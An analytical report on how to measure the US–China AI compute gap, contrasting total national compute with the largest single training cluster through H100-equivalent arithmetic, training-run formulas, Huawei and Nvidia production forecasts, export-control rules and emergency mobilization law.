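# Measuring the US–China compute gap by total national compute or by the largest training cluster

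## What is counted when AI compute is compared

In AI, compute means the arithmetic that chips perform to build and run models. US export controls aim to limit how much of it China can get. Analysts regularly estimate the gap between the two countries, and their results depend on what they count.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. That puts the national totals at roughly 7 to 1. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, compares single sites instead. It finds that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one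 of the largest in China.

Both figures can be right. If America has 7 times China's compute and its biggest site, Colossus 2, is 14 times the size of Horinger, then Colossus 2 holds about twice as large a share of American compute as Horinger holds of Chinese compute. This comparison is rough because the national figure adds up chips over several years, while the site figure covers chips in operation. It is harder to judge which gap better reflects what each country can do with AI, and doing so requires defining some terms.

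### Chips, clusters and sites

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a modern AI model's computation. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. To decide whether an unfamiliar chip belonged in the dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, support for the short number formats common in AI, and memory that can feed data to those circuits quickly.

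A single accelerator chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so engineers divide the work among many thousands. Each chip, or small group of chips, calculates how its share of the data should change the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. The chips then combine their results over a network and start the next step from the updated parameters. If the network is slow, even fast chips are idle part of the time. In this report, a cluster is a set of accelerators connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run.

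A site, or campus, is a location with one or more data center buildings, and it may hold one cluster or several. Public figures mostly describe sites, which makes the two easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, the database behind many of these comparisons, groups buildings that share an operator or a hardware owner and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. At Horinger, for example, the working AI buildings are in two separate zones, and Cottier and Bye estimated their capacity largely from the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs. Cooling towers are a decent guide to how much power a building can use, but they don't show whether its chips can work together with those in the next zone. A site's capacity is therefore an upper limit on the size of any one cluster there.

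Not every large GPU facility is a cluster in the strict sense. Epoch AI used the word more loosely in an older database of more than 500 "GPU clusters", and cautioned that some owners build such facilities without the networking that the most demanding AI work needs.

### Training and inference

A training run is one continuous computation that produces or improves a model. For a large language model, the first and traditionally the largest run is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict each fragment from the ones before it. The data exists before the run starts, and the chips process it in sync.

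Reinforcement learning usually comes later in training. The model attempts a task, such as a math or programming problem, and a grader, often an automatic one, scores the attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The model generates the training data during this process, and generating it can take up much of the computation.

Inference is running a finished model, whether to answer a chatbot user or to generate text or code for training another model. Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference, because it has the model attempt tasks, and generating those attempts is computationally the same as serving a user. A developer can also move many of its chips between training and inference, which is one reason a chip count alone does not show how much training a country does.

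### The H100-equivalent and what it leaves out

Accelerators differ so much that a simple count would mean little, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips.

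> H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

An 8-bit operation uses numbers stored as eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Halving the length usually doubles a chip's peak speed, so the choice of format generally has little effect on how two chips compare. The H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Cottier and Bye count one of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips as about 2.5 H100e and a Huawei Ascend 910C as about 0.76, so it takes more than three of the Huawei chips to match one of the newer Nvidia chips on paper.

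A chip's specified speed covers only arithmetic, and even that figure can be uncertain. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the 910C, so You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, assumed that it is about double the chip's 16-bit speed. For the older Ascend 910B, they found specifications ranging from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the variant.

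Memory speed is the first thing that a tally in H100 equivalents (H100e) omits. A model has to load its parameters from memory to generate each fragment of text, and this often takes longer than the calculations. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules, has low arithmetic speed but unusually fast memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, converts about 1.5 million H20s into only 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 apiece. ChinaTalk adds that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for serving users, so a tally in H100e understates what those chips can do for inference.

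The unit also leaves out networking, which can instead lead it to overstate a chip's usefulness. Before the H20, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, which has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but slower links to other chips. ChinaTalk's tally counts each H800 as one full H100e, though the slower links would matter to a company that wants to join thousands of them for a single training run.

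A chip's H100e score also doesn't reflect the quality of its software. Programmers use Nvidia chips through CUDA, a mature set of tools that most AI code already relies on. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

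Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy, and analysts use it mainly because peak speed is the one number available for nearly every chip. But the choice of unit can change a gap a good deal. In electric power for computing equipment, Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, about 7 times the 170 megawatts in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, its entry on the Chinese campus. In H100e the same two entries stand about 18 to 1, because Huawei's chips do much less arithmetic per watt. (The ratio exceeds 14 because the database has a higher figure for Colossus 2 than the one Cottier and Bye used.)

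### From chips to a training run

The amount of arithmetic in a training run follows from four quantities:

> training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for memory, for one another and for software. Two clusters with equal H100e can have unequal utilization if one has slower links or worse software, since the H100e does not account for either.

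Take Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100e, and suppose that Huawei could put all of it to work on one run. Epoch AI gives the campus a peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. At 16-bit precision, a common format for training, the peak is half that, 8.0 × 10¹⁹. Assume a utilization of 35% and a run of 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

> 8.0 × 10¹⁹ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations

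Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for the chips at Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the same run could total between about 1 × 10²⁶ and 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

A cluster 14 times larger than Horinger, running at the same utilization for the same 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. It could finish Horinger's 90-day run in under a week. Horinger would need about three and a half years to match the larger cluster's 90-day run, and the model would be obsolete by then.

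The 35% figure is an assumption, and so is applying it to both clusters. If the larger cluster reached only 25%, perhaps because so many chips are hard to synchronize, its advantage would fall from 14-fold to 10-fold. If the smaller one reached only 25% instead, because of weaker software, the advantage would grow to nearly 20-fold. Clusters also lose time during long runs when hardware fails and engineers have to restart from a saved copy. Goodput is the share of a cluster's allotted time that goes into useful training steps. With a goodput of 90%, the Horinger run would shrink to about 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations.

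Results from this formula should be compared only at the same numerical precision, because a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI believes major labs now widely do, can perform up to twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time. Operations are also only an input, so a team with better algorithms or data can train a stronger model with fewer of them.

### Three measures

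The first term in the formula is the number of chips. Which chips to count is disputed, and there are three options.

The national total is all the AI compute counted as belonging to a country. It needs a stated rule for what counts because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, companies rent computing power across borders, so a chip's location does not determine who uses it. Epoch AI's figures of 72% and 10% are based on where chips ended up. ChinaTalk's estimate for China also includes chips abroad that Chinese companies access through the cloud.

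The largest single cluster is the largest group of accelerators at one site that one developer can use for one training run. The comparison of Colossus 2 with Horinger is an attempt to measure this, though a site may not be a single cluster.

A developer's fleet is all the compute that one AI developer owns or rents, across every site. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* converts to about 1.7 million H100e. Most leading developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a list of owners is quite different from a list of users. In its record of the largest data centers, Epoch AI names SpaceX's AI division as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user.

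For the United States and China, the national totals and the largest sites at least agree on which country is ahead, but the two measures can disagree. In an invented example, every chip is worth one H100e and every site is a single cluster. Country A has 2 million chips, spread evenly over 40 sites. Country B has 1 million chips, of which 600,000 are at one site, all used by one developer that has no other chips.

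| Measure (toy example) | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | A, 2 to 1 |
| Largest single cluster | 50,000 | 600,000 | B, 12 to 1 |
| Largest developer's fleet, if ten companies in A have four sites each | 200,000 | 600,000 | B, 3 to 1 |
| Largest developer's fleet, if one company in A has 20 sites | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | A, 5 to 3 |

At the same 35% utilization over 90 days, B's big site could train one model with about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, while no site in A could exceed about 1.3 × 10²⁶. But A could do 40 such runs at once, and its chips together would perform twice as many operations as B's. The third measure can favor either country, depending on how A's companies divide the sites among themselves, and neither the national total nor the size of the largest site shows that division.

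## The case for comparing total national compute

People who compare national totals would put country A ahead in the invented example, even though B has a far bigger cluster. They argue that training one very large model is only one use of a country's chips, and that the other uses matter more.

Lennart Heim made this case in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), after the Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed the gap with the leading American models. Heim expected Chinese models to catch up within the year and thought Washington would exaggerate the significance. A manufacturer with one production line can make a flagship product as good as that of a rival with ten factories, but the rival can make far more of the product, spread its fixed costs over more sales and try out new lines. Similarly, Heim argues, export controls can hardly stop China from training one strong model,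 because a single training run takes only a fraction of a country's compute, but they can limit nearly everything else China does with compute. On this view, the United States should guard its lead in total compute and use it across the economy, and not treat every strong Chinese model as a failure of the controls.

Others have since made the same argument. David Feith testified in June 2026 that compute is likely the decisive factor because it allows larger models, more experiments and wider deployment. In May 2026 Anthropic, which has a commercial stake because it competes with Chinese labs, published two scenarios for 2028, the first of which has America defending its compute advantage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) qualifies this argument, saying that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race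 to artificial general intelligence, but that China is pursuing a different approach.

### Users, experiments and developers

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own over many steps, takes up some amount of compute for as long as it works. The number of agents a country can run is therefore:

> agents at work = total compute × share used for serving ÷ compute per agent

If two countries devote the same share of their chips to serving, and their models need the same compute per agent, the ratio of agents equals the ratio of the totals. Heim calls the agents virtual employees. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could field ten times as many, in work ranging from drug discovery to logistics. (Heim's own shares of total compute, 77% for the United States and 12% for China, make the ratio closer to six.)

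Compute per agent may well differ, though. If Chinese models did the same work with half the arithmetic, a sixfold lead would shrink to threefold, and Chinese developers have a strong reason to economize because their compute is scarce. H100e is also a poor measure of capacity to serve users, because it leaves out memory speed. Epoch AI has estimated what Huawei could make in 2026 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory beside an AI processor. Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times as large in arithmetic but 71 times as large in memory bandwidth. For serving users, the gap in new chips may therefore be well under half of what H100e suggests, though still very large.

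A country short of compute also has little to sell abroad, and the evidence on this point fits Heim's argument well. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data center outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. McGuire estimates that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors.

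A country's total compute also limits its research. Before a long training run, developers test their ideas on many smaller ones. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a study for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) suspect that these preparatory runs partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. If a leading run needs 100,000 chips, a country with a million could have five developers each training such a model and still keep half its chips for experiments and users. A country with 100,000 would have to use all of them to train one model.

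Heim concludes that a small total limits how many companies can work at the frontier. China's experience only partly supports this. In mid-2025 Epoch AI described an industry split among dozens of developers, and Chinese state media have written of a "Hundred Model War". The shortage had not kept companies from trying, but it left less compute for each. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. That could be because China has too few chips or because DeepSeek's competitors hold them, and the national total doesn't show which.

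### Chip production

Chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep making or buying them. Its supply of new chips limits how large its later clusters can be, whoever builds them. McGuire calls the aggregate computing power a country produces the best single metric of its ability to make AI hardware. This claim is narrower than Heim's because it doesn't address what the hardware is used for.

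Both McGuire and Epoch AI base their production forecasts on paper speeds, and both use Huawei and Nvidia to represent the two countries.

| | McGuire, median case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Huawei chips, 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | – |
| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
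| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2025 | – | about 5% | – |
| Same, 2026 | under 3% | about 4% | under 4% |
| Same, 2027 | 1% | 2% | about 1%, with Chinese HBM only |

McGuire bases Nvidia's output on a statement by its chief executive that implies about 4.5 million chips in 2025. McGuire then assumes that output grows 50% a year, with each new generation making up 20% of output in its first year and 80% in its second. For Huawei, McGuire assumes an even split in 2026 between the Ascend 910C and the newer Ascend 950, and only 950s in 2027. The 950 is slower on paper than the 910C. McGuire suspects that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is struggling to make fast chips in quantity because export controls prevent it from getting the best manufacturing equipment.

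McGuire presented 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as an extreme assumption, double the highest estimates of Huawei's output. Writing in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had actually made that many. The extreme assumption was therefore the better guess about volume, yet the forecasts for 2026 are still close. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100e, or about 0.6 each, and Nvidia's 5.9 million into 23 million, or about 3.9 each. At those rates, Huawei would need to make about 39 million chips in 2026 to match Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

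Epoch AI's estimate depends mostly on memory. It estimates that Huawei will fit 750,000 of its 2026 chips with slower memory instead of HBM, and build another 430,000 with foreign HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. Only about 240,000 chips will use Chinese HBM. The last 80,000 rely on HBM smuggled in this year, a quantity that Epoch AI infers from jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls highly speculative. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

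The 1% figure is probably too low as a forecast of Huawei's total output, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which are half of this year's units. Huawei's published plans don't include any more of these chips after this generation, but it could change those plans if it runs short of HBM.

McGuire estimates that Google's chips added the equivalent of 34% of Nvidia's output in 2025, and that the Chinese firm Cambricon could add 12% to Huawei's. Including both companies' chips would lower China's share in the high case from about 5% to about 4%.

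Imports can change the compute gap much more. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip similar to the H100 with faster memory. McGuire considered a scenario in which China buys 3 million of them in 2026, about 9% of the computing power Nvidia makes that year. With the high estimate of Huawei's production included, China would get 13 units of compute for every 100 that Nvidia produces, while 91 would go elsewhere. The gap would be 25 to 1 in production but 7 to 1 in new supply. If four Chinese companies split the H200s equally and each put its 750,000 in one place, each would have a site nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating. The scenario supports the claim that chip supply determines cluster size. It also means that the ratio of Huawei's production to Nvidia's can approximate the ratio of national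 totals only if trade between the countries stays closed.

### What a government could concentrate in an emergency

In a war, or a race to build some decisive AI system, a government might move chips from chatbots to one training project. The most compute it could give that project is the national total plus whatever it could rent abroad.

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American compute under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, which implies that the largest American project already has around one and a half times as much as all of China. This result is rough because the two figures come from different dates and methods. A contributor to an online discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, reached a similar conclusion. Huawei had parts for about 1.1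 million Ascend 910Cs, and a single training system made from all of them would match one American site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, as planned for summer 2026. If these estimates are roughly right, China could not catch up just by pooling its compute in one project.

To approach the ceiling, a government first needs the legal power to take the chips. China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026, effective October 1. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reports that the revisions cover the requisition and expropriation of civilian resources, with compensation, and that the grounds for mobilization include threats to the country's "development interests". The state can requisition facilities and equipment once it declares mobilization, according to *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense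 Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief from Datenna, which sells research on Chinese firms. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman argues from an earlier draft that AI developers and the operators of their infrastructure are subject to wartime planning even in peacetime.

The American counterpart is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. It lets the president move defense orders to the front of a company's queue and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government uses the first power regularly but has barely used the second since the Korean War. A company could comply under protest and ask a court to block the order within days. As of February 2026, the act ran only through September. The original act also let the president requisition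 private property, as Schadlow notes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*.

The government could act fastest by taking over an existing cluster and reassigning it. Nothing would have to move, and the change might take days or weeks, but the project would get only that cluster. To use chips from many sites, the government would have to link them over long distances, which is hard to do for a single training run, or move them to one place.

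A new site needs a building, cooling, a network and a lot of electricity. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when even 16 months would normally be very impressive. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for about 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 alone would need about 1.8 gigawatts, about 11 times what Horinger uses, though newer chips may use less. Power plants larger than 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build. Berg and Ho think a determined American government could avoid this delay by diverting gas plants already planned for 2027 and requisitioning power from existing plants nearby.

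With a 90-day training run, such a project would produce its first model about seven months after the order if construction went as fast as at Colossus, or 19 months after if construction took 16 months. Preparatory runs would add more time. A war could also cut off the supply of new chips, especially a war over Taiwan, where Nvidia's chips are made.

In a crisis lasting weeks, the national total says little about what a government could train. It matters much more in a mobilization lasting a year or more, but by then new chips would be arriving that are faster than the ones in storage crates. A government would often do better to leave the old chips where they are and send all the new ones to a single site. American law also makes this easier, since it requires only the power to have government orders filled first. Over a year or more, the case for comparing national totals therefore depends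 on producing new chips rather than reassigning existing ones.

A chip that a government takes for the project stops serving users or running experiments, so it can't count as both a virtual employee and part of an emergency reserve.

### Chips that nobody could combine

Critics object that a national total includes many chips that no one could use together. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written in 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators by the end of that year and China 4.6 million. But Harithas argues that "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." By this reasoning, China needs only enough chips in one place for one of its labs to keep up, and it could match the 100,000-chip cluster that xAI was using in Memphis whatever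 the difference in totals.

Huawei's production target for 2025 shows how a sum of chips can mislead. Epoch AI calculated that 400,000 Ascend chips could in theory perform about 10²⁸ operations in a year. Berg and Ho put xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run known in mid-2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶. The chips' theoretical output would therefore cover 25 such runs, or about nine at 35% utilization. Yet Epoch AI thought they would probably not be enough to train even one leading model, because dozens of developers would share them, much of the computing would go to inference, and large Huawei clusters had a record of poor utilization.

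Since 2022, Beijing has tried to deal with the scattering of its computing power by building a National Unified Computing Power Network, which CSIS likens to an electrical grid. Peng reports in *China is spending billions on a national computing network* that the head of China's data agency has argued for fully integrating the country's computing power, while conceding that concentration brings security problems. A network can make better use of total compute by sending each job to a free data center, which is much easier than running one job across all the data centers at once.

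Defenders of the total can answer that much of the work they care about doesn't require combining chips into one cluster. Ten thousand separate machines can serve users or test ideas as well as one large cluster can. Some of this work also feeds back into training, so chips that could never join a pretraining run can still help make the next model. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim expects more of this work to feed back into training.

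Harithas's argument also depends on total compute more than Harithas acknowledges. China can assemble 100,000 chips in one place because it has millions to draw on, and Harithas expects this strategy to fail in the long run, once a single frontier model needs millions of chips. CSIS forecasts that this could happen by 2030 if training runs keep growing. Until then, a country can be far behind in total compute and still have enough for the largest run anyone is attempting, if someone has put the chips together.

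## The case for comparing the largest single cluster

Analysts who compare the largest clusters care mainly about whether chips are together in one cluster. A frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, is pretrained in a single long run, so the cluster available to that run limits how large the model can be. Idle or distant chips don't raise that limit. If country A in the invented example bought another million chips and spread them over 20 new sites the same size as its existing ones, it could train more models, but none larger than before.

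The argument assumes that developers can't easily spread one training run over several sites and can't make up for a small cluster by running it for longer.

### Why runs can't simply be longer

Horinger would need about three and a half years to match the 90-day run of a cluster 14 times its size. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out why nobody would want to wait that long. Take a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best model it can get by a certain date. Starting early gives the run more time, but it also means buying older chips. If the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts L years before the deadline yields:

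> compute by the deadline ∝ L × e^(−gL)

A longer run raises the first factor and lowers the second. Their product peaks at L = 1/g, so the best run is shorter when chips improve faster. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that hardware improves at a rate of 0.281 a year, which makes the best run about 3.6 years long.

Improvements in training methods shorten the training run further, because a developer mostly has to choose its methods at the start. A growing budget is another reason to start later, unless the developer can add new chips during the run.

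| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Hardware and methods | 1.2 years | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Hardware, methods and budget | 6.5 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| The same, adding chips during the run | 10.2 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Hardware and methods, newer growth rates | 8.6 months | Epoch AI |

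For the last row, Epoch AI assumed that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year and that better methods make each operation go three times as far every year. The natural logarithms of 1.35 and 3 are about 0.30 and 1.10, so:

> L = 1 ÷ (0.30 + 1.10) ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Export controls may slow hardware improvement for Chinese developers, which would give them less reason to wait. But even if their chips didn't improve at all, progress in methods alone would limit a run to about 11 months.

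A longer training run can make up for a threefold difference in cluster size, but not a 14-fold one. A run of 8.6 months at Horinger would total about 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times as many as a 90-day run there. The larger cluster could perform as many in under three weeks.

The limit is fairly soft. By the same formula, a run twice as long as the best one ends up with only about 26% less effective compute. Developers also don't plan toward a fixed date. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many labs start runs at different times, and the lab that releases the most compute-intensive model in any quarter will be one whose run was close to the best length.

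Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though the confidence interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster, by building bigger clusters or by spreading training across more clusters.

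### Getting there first

The size of the largest training run a country can do matters most if the first country to reach some capability gains a lasting advantage. A model that could do much of the work of AI researchers might give its owner that advantage, since it could help build the next model sooner. Suppose training that model takes a single run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. A country whose clusters could only do ten separate runs of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have the same total compute, but all ten of its models would fall short.

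A 14-fold lead would last about 2.4 years if methods improved threefold a year and the country behind learned of every improvement immediately, even if that country added no chips. If its largest cluster also tripled every year, the lead would last about 1.2 years. American compute has historically grown roughly threefold a year, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. China's largest cluster might grow more slowly.

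The weakest step in the argument is from a lead of a year or two to a lasting advantage. The leader would have to use the model for something its rival couldn't undo later. As with Heim's virtual employees, the number of copies it could run would depend on its total compute. A large cluster may let a country get the model first, but how much the country gains from the head start would depend largely on its other chips.

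### What outsiders can check

A site like Colossus 2 is hard to hide. *xAI's Colossus 2*, an account of its construction by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes seven 35-megawatt turbines at a disused power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and the power lines joining the plant to the site. Any country that builds on this scale needs power and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph, so two governments that agreed to limit the size of training clusters could at least identify the sites to check.

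A country's total stock of chips is much harder to observe than its largest cluster. Epoch AI thinks smugglers probably brought tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips into China. CNAS describes how Huawei probably used the company Sophgo as a front to get nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Even legal production is uncertain. For 2026, CNAS averaged two outside estimates and put China's output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is more than twice as high.

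But this advantage is easy to exaggerate. Cottier and Bye's interval for Horinger spans a factor of four, so an estimate of one site can be as uncertain as an estimate of a country's output. And a government that knew others were watching its largest sites could build several medium-sized ones instead.

### Colossus as a yardstick

Huawei has used this measure to advertise its products. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech at the company's annual conference, announced the Atlas 950 SuperCluster for the last quarter of 2026. It would consist of 64 supernodes, groups of accelerators with links so fast that each group works like one computer. Each supernode would hold 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, for a total of about 524,000. Xu compared the design with xAI's Colossus in Memphis, then the world's largest cluster, and said that Huawei's would have 2.5 times the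 processors and 1.3 times the computing power.

Each Huawei chip would therefore be about half as fast as the average chip in Colossus. Xu said openly that Huawei concentrates on connecting more chips because it can't get the most advanced manufacturing. At the planned speed, the SuperCluster would have about 265,000 H100e, more than three times as many as Horinger. But xAI, now part of SpaceX, has since built Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye's comparison implies that it has about 1.1 million H100e, over four times as many as Huawei's design.

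Huawei has also reduced the size of its Ascend 950 supernode. It now holds at most 1,024 chips, an eighth of the number Xu announced, according to *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. A cluster of 524,000 chips would now need 512 supernodes, and more of its traffic would cross the slower links between them. Huawei began offering Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), but this doesn't show that it has connected half a million chips in one cluster.

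Xu's comparison leaves out utilization, which slow links reduce. Huawei says its latest interconnect raises utilization in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026). If the SuperCluster ran at 20% and Colossus at 35%, the SuperCluster's 30% advantage in Xu's comparison would become a deficit of about 26%.

American think tanks have also measured chip exports against Colossus, sometimes loosely. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, describes an order for 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips as more than six times the size of Colossus. That ratio seems to be based on chip counts, since Xu's figures imply that Colossus had about 210,000 chips. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.15 H100e per H20, the order comes to about 195,000 H100e, or roughly one Colossus. Three companies placed the order, so the chips were unlikely to end up in one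 cluster.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department opened the way for sales of the much faster H200 to China, up to a cap that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) puts at about 890,000 chips. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 280,000 of them would put a single developer, DeepSeek, on par with Colossus 2 as it stood in March 2026. With all 890,000, DeepSeek would approach the largest individual data centers that American companies were planning for 2026.

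The H200 is an older chip, but it could still be used for frontier training. According to IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025, including all of the top seven, mainly used chips of the same generation as the H200. IFP also says that developers have kept using earlier generations for frontier training for about four years.

The parity with Colossus 2 would have been brief, since 280,000 H200s are only about a quarter of 1.1 million H100e. The calculation also assumes that DeepSeek could get that many chips and put them in one place. Beijing might have blocked the imports. CNAS wrote in January that Chinese customs had reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while officials discussed exemptions for research.

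### Whose cluster, and whose model

The company with the largest cluster may not have the best model, because a rival may have better researchers or data. Sevilla and colleagues had to assume that the most compute-intensive models would also be the most impressive. This problem matters less when the compute gap is large. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimates, a developer whose methods are a year ahead can match a rival with three times its compute, so cluster size is a poor guide to which of two American companies with similar clusters has the better model. To overcome a 14-fold gap, a developer would have to be about 2.4 years ahead and keep that lead while its rival tried to catch up. Largest-cluster size is therefore much better suited to comparing the two countries than to comparing companies within one of them.

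Ownership complicates this comparison less than it seems to. Renting out a cluster, as SpaceX does with Colossus 1, doesn't change its location, its size, or the largest training run that a tenant of the whole cluster could do. If the tenant is from the same country, the largest run that country could do also stays the same. Renting may make large clusters more important. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer who rents has good reason to wait for cheaper, better hardware, then train briefly on many more chips.

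Splitting a cluster among several tasks is a more serious problem. If the developer at Colossus 2 used three quarters of the site to serve users and run experiments, the remaining quarter would still be about three and a half times the size of all of Horinger. If it kept only a twentieth for one training run, that run would have fewer chips than Horinger could provide. The developer could reassign the rest within days in an emergency, but in ordinary times it would have to turn away paying customers to do so. The size of the largest cluster therefore measures a developer's capacity for training, and records of actual runs are needed to see how much of that capacity it used.

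### Limits on concentration

If the largest cluster matters most, a limit on the number of chips a country can buy is only part of an export policy. The January 2026 rule on the H200 (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to 50% of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. CNAS calculates that this would allow the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, about twice the capacity of the world's largest data center as of December 2025. Ten Chinese companies with 89,000 chips each would use as much of the cap as one company with 890,000, but the largest possible training run would be ten times as big if one company had all the chips.

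In November 2026, the United States adopted a limit closer to this idea for chips outside China that Chinese companies use remotely. Until then, export controls hadn't barred data centers from renting such chips to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains.

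TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The H200 scores 15,840, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, so the threshold is:

> 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H200s

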